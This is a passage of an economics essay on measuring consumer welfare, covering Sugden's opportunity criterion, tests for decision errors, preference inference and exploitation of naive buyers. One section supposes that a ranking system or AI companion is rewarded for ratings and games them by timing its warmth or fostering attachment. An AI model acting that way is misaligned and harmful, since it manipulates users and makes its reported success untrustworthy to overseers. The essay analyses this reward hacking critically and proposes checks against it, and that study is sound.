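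Researchers have good replies. Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik argued that a result often reverses only if people use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. Researchers can also compare medians, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however the levels are spaced. In *Happy Times* (2023), Shuo Liu and Nick Netzer proposed using response times. People whose feelings are close to the border between two answers take longer to decide, so response times help distinguish between people who give the same answer. Their data contradicted some of the usual statistical assumptions but broadly supported the conclusions researchers draw from them.

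The objection is therefore a reason to check results under different spacings rather than discard them. It is most serious when an influence helps some people and harms others, because the average then depends on how the gains compare with the losses. Asking people how many hours they felt happy would also help, since hours have a natural spacing that "often" and "sometimes" lack.

### Getting used to things

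People's reported life satisfaction often returns to about its earlier level after major changes in their lives. Andrew Clark and colleagues (2008) found this pattern in 20 years of German data after marriage, divorce and the death of a spouse, though men showed little sign of adapting to unemployment. If feelings fully recover from a harm, reports taken a few years later will not show it.

Someone who judges welfare by feelings can accept part of this. If a person really feels as well as before, the harm was temporary, and the integral still includes the bad months. It is harder to handle cases where people lower their standards. The economist Amartya Sen objected that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to be content with very little. Similarly, a viewer who is tired every morning may come to regard this as normal and report feeling fine. Researchers can look for this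 by also measuring sleep or alertness, or by asking people to rate their old and new lives on the same occasion. But if the viewer feels no worse and the only evidence of harm is less sleep, an analyst who calls them worse off is relying on something other than their feelings.

### When a system is rewarded for good reports

Self-reports are useful evidence about a platform partly because the platform has been optimizing something other than those reports. Some ranking systems already use surveys, and a system rewarded for high ratings could raise them without improving anyone's life.

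It could do this without any false answers. Suppose a system asks the viewer to rate the evening just before bed. If only pleasure counts, the three lengths score 5, 10 and 12, so the system would learn to keep the videos playing. The tiredness comes the next day, when nobody asks about it. An AI companion could learn to be as warm as possible just before a rating, or to create an attachment that makes users reluctant to give it a low score. Asking about several feelings and weighing them as Bernheim and colleagues do would not prevent this, because the system could influence each of those answers too.

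Asking at random times, including the next day, would make the ratings harder to game. So would having someone outside the company ask the questions and comparing users with a randomly chosen group that doesn't have the feature. The company could also keep some measures, such as loneliness or sleep, out of the system's objective and use them only as a check. But if the company repeatedly changes the system until those measures look good, it is also optimizing them, though more slowly.

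## Protecting opportunities instead of measuring welfare

Higher ratings or longer viewing times don't show that a platform has improved its users' lives. The economist Robert Sugden proposes a standard that doesn't use ratings or choices to measure welfare. In his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*, he argues that economists should ask what options people have and let them decide what to do with those options. He offers this as an alternative to correcting people's mistakes, an approach that he and other critics say assumes an inner rational agent.

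### Advice to citizens

Most welfare economists write as if they were advising a planner who wants to make people better off. As a contractarian, Sugden instead addresses citizens themselves, as people looking for arrangements that each of them has reason to accept. *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* compares this to advising a 30-year-old on a pension. The adviser can say that a larger pension is better than a smaller one without knowing whether the client will eventually want a world cruise, need to pay for care, or leave everything to a home for stray dogs. The adviser may think some of these uses of money are better than others, but it isn't the adviser's job to choose among them.

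The analogy works well for pensions, because people can spend money on almost anything and having more of it rarely causes trouble. It works less well for options that tempt people just by being there, such as cake in the kitchen.

### Ranking sets of options

One set of options offers more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other set and something else. For someone who can watch 30 or 60 minutes of video, also being able to watch 90 is a gain, even if they never do it or always regret it. But if one service offers 30 or 60 minutes and another offers 60 or 90, the criterion doesn't rank them, because neither set contains the other.

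People's opportunities also depend on each other, since one person's purchases can raise the price that someone else pays. Sugden's second criterion, for whole markets, is therefore that every group of consumers should be able to make any feasible combination of trades among themselves that they might all want (Sugden, 2025, *The market as a public space*). He and Ben McQuillin have shown that every competitive equilibrium meets this condition.

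Suppose apples cost $1 each, loaves cost $2 each, and Norma considers giving Norman four apples for two loaves. Both sides of the trade are worth $4, so each of them can already make the same exchange at market prices. If the trade were four apples for one loaf, Norma could do better by selling the apples for $4, buying a loaf and keeping $2. Any trade within a group either leaves the value of everyone's goods unchanged, so they can all make it in the market, or reduces the value of someone's goods, so that person can do better in the market.

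The proof assumes that people would rather pay less and receive more, but their tastes can otherwise change from hour to hour. Bernheim and Rangel also allow for inconsistent consumers in their theorem about markets, but they conclude that the outcome is efficient. Sugden concludes only that people can make the trades they might want, which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

The result can fail when a product has a large fixed cost. Suppose an app costs $100 to develop and nothing to copy, and three people would pay $60, $30 and $20 for it. Together they would pay $110, but no single price brings in more than $60. The developer could cover the cost only by charging them different amounts. Sugden still favors a presumption against personalized prices, partly because sellers can use what shoppers reveal while browsing to charge them more. He prefers that firms offer different versions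 at different prices, with every version available to everyone.

### Responsibility for inconsistent choices

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden argues that it can make sense for people to want more options even when they can't predict what they will do with them. A person can regard their future preferences as their own, even if they don't know what these will be or would now like them to be different. Sugden calls someone who takes this attitude a responsible agent. On this view, a viewer who plans to watch for 30 minutes and then watches for 60 has made both decisions, and the earlier one has no special authority over what their later self chooses.

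This attitude leaves little room for people who want to restrict their own choices. In Sugden's formal work, the chance to give up future options has no value. He also points out that markets are bad at providing such restrictions. One company can sell a phone lock, but another can sell a way to open it, so a person who wants a lock they can't escape may need the law to ban the second sale.

### Influence that closes off options

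In *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, Lyons and Sugden (2023) develop this approach into rules for firms. Consumers with normal expectations about a market must be able to understand what they are agreeing to, and a firm must not hinder them from leaving or dealing with its competitors. It also must not knowingly exploit someone whose ability to understand or compare offers is observably impaired, such as a recently bereaved person planning a funeral.

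Hidden charges violate these rules, as do offers that expire before anyone can compare them and subscriptions that people can start online but must cancel by phone. Lyons and Sugden suggest that leaving should be as easy as joining. They also count some omissions as deception, for instance when a free social network doesn't make users aware that its use of their data could lead to personalized prices or a loss of privacy.

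A firm can break these rules even when its behavior increases total welfare. In one of Lyons and Sugden's examples, Arthur, an 85-year-old widower, has a good pension but a failing memory, and runs up bank charges. The bank uses the income from these charges to offer cheaper accounts, which benefit Bella, a single mother on a low income. An economist who adds up welfare might approve, because the money matters more to Bella than to Arthur. Lyons and Sugden think the bank may still have treated Arthur unfairly, and that Bella's gain is irrelevant to that question.

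The opportunity criterion also makes it easy to object when someone removes an option. Allcott and Taubinsky had to estimate people's mistakes before they could conclude that banning incandescent bulbs did more harm than good. Under Sugden's criterion, the ban is a loss of opportunity whatever they found. But it would still count as a loss if almost everyone who bought the bulbs had misunderstood the cost.

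### Autoplay with an off switch

Suppose a video app has autoplay on by default and a visible button that turns it off. The viewer can still watch for 30, 60 or 90 minutes, and can now also let the videos run without touching the screen. This added option is a gain under the criterion, even though the viewer now watches for 90 minutes instead of 60 and might prefer 60 on reflection. Banning autoplay would be a loss under the same criterion, so the off switch in the European Commission's draft Digital Fairness Act fits Sugden's approach much better than a ban does.

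This design doesn't break Lyons and Sugden's rules either, because it deceives nobody and stopping is as easy as starting. Researchers often define dark patterns as designs that exploit cognitive biases, but Lyons and Sugden reject this test. Their example is an insurance policy that car dealers in Britain sell as an add-on. Buyers could typically get equivalent cover elsewhere for much less, yet more than 90 percent of sales take place as add-ons. Perhaps the excitement of the showroom misled these buyers into getting insurance they didn't really want, or perhaps they wanted it and would never have got around to buying it later. Lyons and Sugden argue that choosing between these explanations requires a standard for how much attention people should give each consideration, and that economics doesn't provide one.

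However, their own rule against deception needs some standard of this kind. It forbids "misleading salience", which means drawing people's attention away from what is likely to matter most. The rule is easy to apply to the price of printer ink cartridges, which almost every buyer will need, but much harder to apply to a video feed, where someone would have to decide how prominent tomorrow's tiredness should be. Lyons and Sugden could appeal to what consumers normally expect. But then a practice that once misled people can become fair as they get used to it, and most viewers now expect autoplay.

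The rule about vulnerable consumers doesn't fill the gap, because it only prohibits giving them worse terms than other people get. An app would break the rule if it worked out which viewers found it hardest to stop and hid the off switch from them, but not if it gave everyone the same switch, even if some viewers found that switch much harder to use.

An influencer who hides nothing and leaves every option open can therefore still steer people a great deal. Sugden regards persuasion without deception as legitimate, including advertising that targets the people most likely to respond to it. By the same reasoning, he would have little objection to an AI companion that is openly artificial and very good at making people want to come back. Lyons and Sugden intend their rules to complement other standards, and they accept that governments may sometimes act paternalistically if voters have approved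 it. But a government can't use their rules to determine whether autoplay is against the viewer's interests.

### People who want fewer options

People who ask for help in limiting their own choices are a harder case for Sugden. He accepts that some people want this help, for example to resist addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he thinks such cases are exceptional. They may be more common on social media. In the phone experiment, most of the people who could limit their own use were still doing so after many weeks. In a reply to his critics, Sugden concedes that he was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people acknowledge self-control problems.

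His approach can handle these cases, because citizens can agree to have an error corrected if they recognize it as one. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print in insurance contracts, so they could reasonably approve of a regulator that makes firms display the important clauses clearly. Sunstein defends fuel economy rules for cars by arguing that buyers neglect fuel costs. Sugden replies that a contractarian can use this argument only if the buyers themselves think they neglect those costs. A viewer who says "I always watch for longer than I meant to" could therefore ask for a strict limit, but nobody could impose one on a viewer who sees no problem. This test is weak where people haven't noticed an influence, because they can't acknowledge it.

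Dold and Rizzo object that people also care about agency, the feeling of being competent and in control, and may prefer fewer options if that supports it. In their example, a hypermarket opens in a small German town, and residents may shop there because it is cheap but wish they could stay away because of what it does to their habits. Sugden replies that people can pursue a sense of agency through the options they have, just as they can pursue health. But he admits he had not considered cases where one person's new options directly weaken other people's sense of agency, for instance if the hypermarket's customers spread their new tastes to everyone else.

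TikTok raises a similar problem. The students who would pay to have everyone leave it, themselves included, gained the option of using the app but lost the option of living on a campus where nobody used it. Neither their old set of options nor their new one contains the other, so the individual criterion doesn't determine whether TikTok made them better or worse off. Sugden suggests that people may want one thing as voters and another as shoppers. He does not claim that either preference has more authority, but he addresses his own advice to shoppers.

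### Whether economists can still rank options

The philosopher Johanna Thoma agrees with Sugden that economists shouldn't attribute complete hidden rankings to people, but argues that his criticism doesn't defeat Bernheim and Rangel's approach. On her account, a person may reasonably weigh the features they care about, such as a snack's taste, price and healthiness, in more than one way. If someone understands the options and takes cake in one frame and fruit in another, each choice reflects one acceptable weighting, so P* is right to leave the two unranked. Where the person's choices agree, economists can use P* to rank the options without assuming an inner rational agent, so Thoma sees no need to rank only sets of options.

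Sugden answers that what matters to people may change with the context as much as their choices do. He cites Kahneman's maxim that people overrate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. Sugden may well be right, but his point hardly weakens P*, which already allows for choices that change with the frame. It is a better objection to discarding a choice as a mistake, because an analyst who does that has to assume that the person's aims would stay the same without the mistake.

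Bernheim replied to the book in 2021 that he discards choices only when they rest on errors of fact or logic. Sugden accepts this for Norma's boxes of fruit, but not for an experiment on compound interest by Bernheim and his colleagues. Suppose Norma puts one value on $100 that grows by 7 percent a year for ten years, and a different value on $100 that becomes $197 after ten years, though the two investments are the same. If she turns out not to understand compound interest, Bernheim trusts her second valuation. Sugden objects that the interest rate and the final sum are equally correct descriptions, like the same statement in two languages. Someone without financial training may never work out the final sum, so she may have no false belief about it to correct.

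Bernheim suggests finding out which information Norma would pay for. She might pay to learn the final sum when told only the rate, but pay nothing to learn the rate when she already knows the sum. That would be a good reason to trust the valuation she makes when she knows the sum, because Norma herself would have shown which description matters to her.

Bernheim also points out that a market either meets Sugden's criterion or fails it, so the criterion can't compare two imperfect markets, as most policy questions require. Sugden concedes this and sketches an extension, in which opportunity increases when groups of people can make more of the trades that are feasible for them. Opening trade between two isolated economies would then count as an increase, even if price changes left some people able to buy less. The extension helps, but it would leave many pairs of policies unranked and does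 not measure how large a loss is. Bernheim, by contrast, counts dozens of studies that have used his and Rangel's approach, at least implicitly.

### Inconsistency without error

In *Escaping Paternalism* (2020), Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that inconsistent choices need not be mistakes. They propose a broader idea, inclusive rationality, under which people are rational if they act purposefully on their own preferences and beliefs, within the limits of their minds and circumstances. Their preferences don't have to satisfy economists' axioms. Someone who is still discovering what they like will contradict their earlier choices, and someone who can't compare two options may pick a different one each day. A person might also refuse to touch their savings while paying interest on a credit card, because that rule helps them control their spending.

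Rizzo and Whitman add that if people form their preferences only when they choose, an economist can't point to earlier preferences to show that a choice was wrong. Thoma answers that a choice can still fail to serve the things a person cares about, such as price or taste. Thoma seems right about choices based on clear misunderstandings, which are the only choices Bernheim wants to exclude. Rizzo and Whitman's argument is stronger against economists who treat a change of mind as evidence of error in itself.

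Their argument limits what both critics and defenders of an influence can claim. If the viewer forms a preference for watching 90 minutes only as the next video starts, a critic can't say that autoplay overrode a settled wish to stop at 60. The company also can't say that it merely gave the viewer what they already wanted, since its design helped to produce the preference.

Thoma, Bernheim, Dold and Rizzo all accept at least part of Sugden's case against the idea of an inner rational agent. They and Sugden still disagree about how to proceed without one. Bernheim and Thoma would rank options wherever a person's informed choices agree, while Sugden would stop ranking outcomes and protect people's access to them. If a viewer understands autoplay, sees the off switch and keeps watching, neither approach gives a critic grounds to say that autoplay did harm.

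## Whether mistakes can be identified from evidence

Bernheim and Thoma would set aside a choice only if the person misunderstood it, so someone has to be able to tell when that has happened. All the other standards except Sugden's opportunity criterion also need a way to tell which choices to discount.

### Why a false alarm is worse than a miss

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) call a choice improvable if a planner with the chooser's information and aims, but able to optimize perfectly, would choose differently. They avoid the word "mistake" because a person may be right to save effort with a rule of thumb, even though a planner who could calculate without effort would do better.

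When a test flags a choice as improvable, the economist drops that choice from the welfare-relevant domain. Passing a test shows only that a choice lacks the flaw the test checks for. A test that misses many bad choices can still be useful, because other tests may catch them. But if a test flags a sound choice, the economist discards good evidence about what the person wants, and further tests won't recover it.

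Suppose Norma usually takes salad over soup but once takes the soup. If that choice was a mistake and the economist misses it, P* leaves the two dishes unranked and nobody overrules her. If she had a good reason and the economist wrongly discards the choice, P* ranks salad above soup, and a planner may take away a soup she wanted. This argument for caution in discarding choices is weaker when a person makes the same mistake every time, because missing it then produces a wrong ranking. It also applies only to overruling people. A regulator deciding which products to investigate could reasonably accept more false alarms.

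### Three tests of the same choices

Bernheim and colleagues compared three tests in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. In the main experiment, 999 Americans each made 20 choices and had a one-in-five chance of being paid according to one of them.

Some choices involved risk, such as one between $25 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The safe option was worth a dollar more than the gamble in half of these tasks and a dollar less in the other half, so people who cared only about average winnings would choose the safe option half the time. Choosing it more often shows risk aversion over small stakes.

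Other tasks multiplied both chances by 0.2, so the choice became a 20 percent chance of $25 or a 16 percent chance of $30. Under expected utility theory, this should not change which option a person prefers, but many people switch to the riskier option, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

The researchers also made a riskless version of each task, in which every ticket in a bag paid the same amount and participants had to work out that amount. The choice above became $25 or 0.8 × $30 (that is, $24), both for certain. Anyone who prefers more money to less should take the $25, so taking the other option is an objective error.

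The first test checks whether participants understand their options. They fill in a table of the chances and payments for each option, and the economist discards a choice if the table is wrong. In the confidence test, participants rate how sure they are of their choices from 0 to 100, and the economist discards those they are unsure about. Pattern matching involves checking whether a pattern in the risky choices also appears as an error in the riskless ones. If it does, the economist attributes both to the same faulty thinking.

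Participants who filled in the tables before choosing took the safe option 74 percent of the time when it was a certain payment. They took the safer option 15 percentage points less often when both chances were reduced, a difference known as the common ratio effect. They got 11 percent of the tables for risky options wrong.

| Test | Choices compared | Safe option chosen | Common ratio effect |
|---|---|---|---|
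| Understanding | Table correct | 75% | 15 points |
| | Table wrong | 67% | 8 points |
| Confidence | 50 or above | 78% | 19 points |
| | Below 50 | 43% | −15 points |
| Pattern matching | Risky tasks | 76% | 17 points |
| | Riskless tasks | 64% | 14 points |

(The last four rows come from participants who saw the tables only after making all their choices, so that the tables could not affect their answers.)

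Risk aversion and the common ratio effect were both stronger among people who understood the task, so the test of understanding gives no reason to call either one a mistake. The other two tests contradict each other. Pattern matching implies that both patterns are errors, because they also appear where there is no risk. The confidence test implies that the people who don't show these patterns are mistaken. An economist's view of what people want from a gamble would therefore depend on which test the economist used.

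### What the test of understanding misses

The riskless tasks also show how many errors each test catches. Participants who filled in tables first took the smaller amount in 11 percent of these tasks. In about a quarter of those cases, they had filled in the whole table correctly and still chose the smaller of two certain amounts. Bernheim and colleagues suspect that some of these participants didn't trust their own arithmetic. When only one option required a calculation, participants chose the one that didn't in 68 percent of these unexplained errors.

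The test of understanding probably misses more mistakes in risky tasks, where there is more to misunderstand. In 1,614 cases, the same person faced the same gamble twice, with a different safe alternative each time. In 6 percent of these cases, the person turned down the better safe option but accepted the worse one. The test flagged only a quarter of these reversals, though some may have come from people who hardly cared which option they got.

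Asking more questions would not necessarily help. An economist has to ask about a gamble's average payment to catch errors by people who want to know it, but will then also flag people who don't know the average because it is irrelevant to their choice.

### What people mean by low confidence

To find out why the confidence test flagged risk-takers, Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 new participants to explain their doubts, using a list of eight reasons with examples. For half of the risky choices they explained, the most important reason was that they couldn't know what their chosen option would pay. Reasons that suggest a poor decision, such as misunderstanding the options or relying on a bad shortcut, were the most important for only 22 percent, compared with 52 percent in riskless tasks. Someone who takes a gamble may therefore report low confidence only because the gamble might not pay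 off.

The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber, who have done much of the recent work on such measures, dispute this reading. Their own question asks people how certain they are that they made their best decision, given their preferences and information. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"* (2026), they repeated the survey with 206 people and got almost the same result. But they then asked what people meant by saying they couldn't know what they would get. Among those who had given this as their main reason, 74 percent said that not knowing the payment made them unsure which option they preferred. On this evidence, most people had understood the question, and the risk made the decision itself difficult.

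Enke and Graeber also examined 948 similar problems from an earlier dataset, in which people faced each choice five times. Their choices were less consistent when the gamble's possible payments were further apart, which fits the idea that risk makes choosing harder.

Their result changes how to interpret the answers, but it doesn't make low confidence a good reason to overrule someone. Enke and Graeber agree that low confidence doesn't reliably indicate that a choice could be improved, and say they never proposed it as a general way to detect mistakes. In earlier work, Enke, Graeber and Oprea had found that confidence correlated strongly with performance in some tasks, but not at all, or even negatively, in others. Enke and Graeber acknowledge that some of their own papers were imprecise about this.

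Enke and Graeber suggest that many apparent anomalies reflect imperfect information, including information about one's own tastes. Suppose someone isn't sure how much they dislike risk and makes the most sensible choice they can given that doubt. If nothing could resolve the doubt, a planner with the same information would make the same choice, so the choice can't be improved. This is close to normative ambiguity, except that Enke and Graeber allow for a true preference that the person can't see clearly.

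### When errors in one task explain choices in another

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea 2024) provides the strongest case for pattern matching. Oprea described each gamble as 100 boxes of money. For example, 90 boxes might contain $25 each and 10 might contain nothing. In the risky version, participants received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the riskless version, called a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 here.

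People usually value a small chance of a gain at more than its average payment and a large chance at less, and do the reverse for losses. This fourfold pattern is a main source of evidence for prospect theory, the best-known psychological account of choice under risk. In Oprea's main experiment, with 184 people, the pattern was about 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the gambles, even though valuing a mirror at anything other than its average loses money. People who deviated more from the average in the mirrors also tended to deviate more in the gambles (correlation 0.62). Oprea concluded that these anomalies mostly reflect the difficulty of valuing complicated options, and that economists should leave them out of judgments about welfare.

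Critics replied that many participants had not realized that the mirrors carried no risk. According to a reanalysis on the research blog Data Colada, most participants who made no errors on the comprehension questions valued the mirrors correctly and still valued the gambles as prospect theory predicts. Oprea answered in 2025 that the pattern persists on average even in this group, and that the critics had overestimated how many people were confused.

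Bernheim and colleagues' experiments help here because they show what people thought they were choosing. When participants described a riskless option as risky, they took the "safe" option 71 percent of the time, and the common ratio effect was 23 points. When they recognized that there was no risk, they took the "safe" option 53 percent of the time, and the effect was 4 points. In another experiment, 1,200 people saw displays modeled on Oprea's. A prominent reminder that the riskless tasks involved no risk reduced the preference for the "safe" option in those tasks from 60 to 53 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from people who simply take the larger amount. In the risky tasks, the preference stayed at about 77 percent.

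Oprea also argued that people who fail comprehension questions may be inattentive, and so take the same shortcuts in every task. If so, careful participants should be less risk averse in real gambles too. In Bernheim and colleagues' data, they were slightly more risk averse.

These results are good evidence against inferring from people's errors in riskless tasks that risk aversion is a mistake, at least for the two patterns Bernheim and colleagues studied. Their experiments used choices between two options, whereas Oprea mostly asked for dollar values, so complexity may still play a larger part in the fourfold pattern. The results also don't prove that risk aversion over a few dollars is a considered preference. Risk aversion persisted in every treatment, but the one test that held up fairly well is known to miss a quarter of errors in an easier setting.

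### Why behavior alone cannot separate wants from errors

Better experiments might improve all three tests, but there is also a limit in principle. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. A reward function R scores each action in each situation by how much the person wants it. A planner p turns those wants into behavior, including any biases along the way. The result is a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

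p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows π completely, so watching for longer would add nothing. They prove that every possible R is still compatible with it. The proof is short: for any R, there is a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. The video viewer shows the problem in two lines:

- The viewer wants 90 minutes most and always picks what they want most, so they watch for 90.
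- The viewer wants 90 minutes least and always picks what they want least, so they watch for 90.

The second explanation is absurd, and scientists would normally reject it by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. By this measure, the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because reversing both the wants and the planner adds only two minus signs.

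Simplicity may even favor explanations with no content. Any explanation that fits must generate the person's behavior, so it can't be much simpler than the behavior. But an observer can describe the behavior and add only that the person wants nothing and just acts this way, or that at every moment they want exactly what they are doing. These are among the simplest explanations that fit. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it appears. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are more complex but don't prove it.

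They also give an example without perverse motives. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out that her cards will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and infers from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her call is the same either way. Knowing how she reached the decision could distinguish the two cases, but only if an observer could tell which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob.

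To get further, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, about what people are likely to want or how they are likely to go wrong. People share many of these assumptions, which is why they often agree about when someone else is being irrational. Bernheim and colleagues can count errors in the riskless tasks because they assume that participants prefer more money to less, and they can use the tables because they assume that people try to fill them in correctly. Those assumptions are hard to doubt, but it is much less safe to assume that a plan made the evening before shows what a viewer really wants.

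The theorem also limits what a company can learn from the success of its own influence. If people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement, their purchases are consistent with both the claim that they want it and the claim that the advertisement overrode what they want. The company can't tell which is true by collecting more sales data of the same kind.

### When biased and unbiased users produce the same data

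One might hope to escape this result by ruling out absurd planners. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, show that the problem can remain even if everyone wants success and learns from experience in a sensible way. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which succeeds with some fixed probability. An AI system sees the choices but not how well they turned out. A biased user misperceives some outcomes, seeing a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then seems to succeed with probability

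ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

Suppose one option works 40 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and the user recognizes every success but mistakes half of the failures for successes. The options then seem to work 70 and 80 percent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really did work that often, and who had the same initial beliefs and way of choosing, would produce the same distribution of choices. No method that uses only the choices can tell these two users apart better than a coin toss, however many choices are observed. The system would overestimate how well both options serve the biased user, though the better option would still look better. If the user mistook failures for successes more often than they recognized successes, the worse option would look better.

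Biechy and colleagues then let the system intervene by making the chosen option fail several times in a row. They applied this to a form of confirmation bias, in which users who already expect an option to succeed tend to see its failures as successes. Unbiased users soon give up on the failing option, while biased users stay with it. In simulations, the two types became easy to tell apart after 16 rounds if the system could make users keep choosing the option, and after 27 if they were free to leave.

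Intervening by forcing failures reveals nothing if users recognize every failure but overlook some successes, because both types of user see the failures correctly. It is also unknown whether a system could detect confirmation bias from choices alone. The simulated users had only the biases that the researchers gave them, whereas a real person might stay with a failing option out of habit, or because they rightly believe the failures are temporary. Biechy and colleagues note that 16 failures in a row would drive many people away, and say that real systems should never fabricate outcomes. They recommend tests with consenting participants, low stakes and evidence that participants can check.

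### What would settle the matter

Giving people true information can also show that they made a mistake. The reminder in Bernheim and colleagues' experiment was accurate, and the change in participants' riskless choices showed that many had misread the task. To show that some other choice is improvable, researchers would first have to state what they think the person wants and which fact the person has wrong. They could then correct that fact for a randomly chosen group and give everyone else unrelated information, as Allcott and Taubinsky did with light bulbs.

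Researchers would also need to try the test on tasks with known right answers, as Bernheim and colleagues did, to learn how often it flags sound choices as mistakes. There is still little evidence on how the three tests perform outside risky choice, and Bernheim and colleagues ask for such trials there.

A video app could test whether viewers lose track of time by showing a clock to a randomly chosen half of its users and an equally visible but irrelevant display to the other half. If users with the clock stopped earlier and said they had thought less time had passed, that would be good evidence that some of the longer sessions could have been improved. If they looked at the clock and kept watching, losing track of time would be a less likely explanation for long sessions, but the experiment would not show whether the extra half hour was worth the tiredness.

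## How firms profit from consumers who misjudge themselves

If someone joins a gym expecting to go ten times a month and goes four times, an observer can see that they were wrong without knowing how much they value exercise. Naivete is the failure to foresee one's own later behavior or a product's later charges. When a firm's profits depend on naivete, a critic might be able to call the practice exploitation because of the false belief alone, without deciding which of the person's aims should count.

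Economists usually define exploitation loosely. Kőszegi (2014), in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, traces research on exploitative contracts to the recognition that people often fail to act in their best interests, and that firms may know this better than they do. This assumes a standard for best interests. Under a narrower definition, a contract is exploitative if the firm profits from it, the person accepted it because of a false belief about their own behavior or the charges, and they would have refused it if they had known the truth.

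### Hidden charges

The narrow definition works best for hidden charges. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) studies products with a base good and an add-on, such as a printer and its ink or a hotel room and its parking. It cites a finding that only 3 percent of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer. In the paper's model, naive buyers compare only base prices. Informed buyers expect the add-on to be expensive and can make an effort to avoid it, for instance by printing less.

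Suppose the base good costs c dollars to supply. The add-on costs nothing to supply and sells for $20, and avoiding it takes effort worth $5. Half of all buyers are naive. Each firm earns an average of $10 per buyer from the add-on, and competition forces it to pass this on by selling the base good for c − 10. Naive buyers pay c − 10 + 20 = c + 10. Informed buyers pay c − 10 and spend effort worth $5, for a total of c − 5.

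An honest competitor could advertise the other firms' add-on charge, price the base good at c and give the add-on away. Buyers who miss the advertisement see only that its base price is $10 higher than everyone else's. Buyers who understand it learn how to avoid the add-on, and they would rather bear c − 5 at another firm than pay c at the honest one, so the honest firm attracts nobody. It helps buyers by teaching them about the charge but earns nothing from doing so, which Gabaix and Laibson call the curse of debiasing.

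Educating only some of the naive buyers can even hurt the rest.

| Naive share | Base price | Add-on price | Naive buyers pay | Informed buyers bear | Wasted effort per buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | c − 10 | $20 | c + 10 | c − 5 | $2.50 |
| 30% | c − 6 | $20 | c + 14 | c − 1 | $3.50 |
| 20% | c − 5 | $5 | c | c | $0 |

When fewer buyers pay for the add-on, firms discount the base good less, so each remaining naive buyer pays more in total. More people also waste effort avoiding the add-on. Once the naive share falls below a quarter, a firm earns more by selling the add-on to everyone for $5 than by selling it to naive buyers for $20, so it no longer gains from hiding the price. Gabaix and Laibson note that firms may also keep showing their prices in a market with more naive buyers, if one firm's advertising would inform enough of them. But if every firm hides its prices, no firm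 gains by being the first to reveal them.

Gabaix and Laibson judge welfare by what people pay plus the effort they spend. Naive and informed buyers want the same things, so the analyst only has to correct a belief about a price. This is the least controversial form of debiased preference. But their measure of the social loss, $2.50 per buyer in the first case, counts only the wasted effort. The extra $10 that each naive buyer pays funds a $10 discount for an informed buyer, whose effort uses up half of that discount. A regulator who looked only at the social loss would miss most of what the naive buyers lost.

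### Products that look better than they are

Buyers can also misjudge a product. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that uses data on similar users to work out which products will look better than they are. Each product is either good or bad, and a user learns which by using it. Only a bad product can disappoint the user, and it eventually will, but some bad products are "glossy", meaning that something such as an attractive appearance or a delayed cost hides their faults for a while.

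The user knows that some products are glossy but can't tell which ones. The platform can, and the user's only mistake is not realizing that it can. A user who did realize this might ask why the platform was offering this product and not another.

Suppose a good product is worth $1 to the user and a bad one nothing, the user thinks the two are equally likely, and half of all bad products are glossy. The platform charges 50 cents, the most the user will pay. A product that isn't glossy has a two-thirds chance of being good, so at first the user gains about 17 cents on average by buying it. A glossy product is certainly bad, so the user loses the 50 cents.

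The platform chooses whether to offer glossy products based on how long the gloss lasts. If it fades quickly, the user will soon discover the faults and stop buying, so the platform profits more by steering the user away from glossy products. In this case, the platform's knowledge makes the user better off. If the gloss lasts, the user's opinion of a bad product improves for as long as no faults appear, and the platform can keep raising the price. The user is then worse off than if the platform had known nothing. The platform's profits rise in both cases.

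In a working-paper version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), the same economists prove that when gloss lasts, a wider choice of products can make users worse off, because it gives the platform more glossy products to pick from. The proof requires that there are already enough products and users start with similar, uncertain opinions of them. The economists also show that users who understood what the platform knew could treat any unexpected offer as a warning. In that equilibrium, the platform could not use its knowledge.

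Acemoglu and colleagues judge users' welfare by the true quality of what they buy. They can do this without ranking anyone's aims only because nobody in the model enjoys gloss for its own sake. Someone who buys a phone partly for its looks gets some of what they wanted, and an analyst who called those looks gloss would be deciding that they shouldn't matter. The model gives conditions for harm, but it doesn't show how long gloss lasts on real platforms, so it isn't evidence that harm is common.

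### Paying for a gym and not going

Hidden charges and glossy products mislead people about what they are buying, but people can also misjudge themselves. In *Contract Design and Self-Control*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2004) ask what contracts firms would offer to people who underestimate their own present bias. They find that firms would price each use below what it costs them to provide for goods like gym visits, where the effort comes before the benefit, and above cost for goods like credit card spending, where the pleasure comes first. In both cases, firms would also make it costly to leave and charge some of the fees late in the contract.

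Suppose a gym member could go on ten days each month, and each visit brings $10 of later health benefits. The effort of going ranges evenly from $0 on the easiest day to $10 on the hardest, and each visit costs the gym $4. When planning, the member thinks a visit is worth making if the effort and the price total less than $10. But present bias multiplies later benefits by β = 0.6, so the member will actually go only if the total is less than $6.

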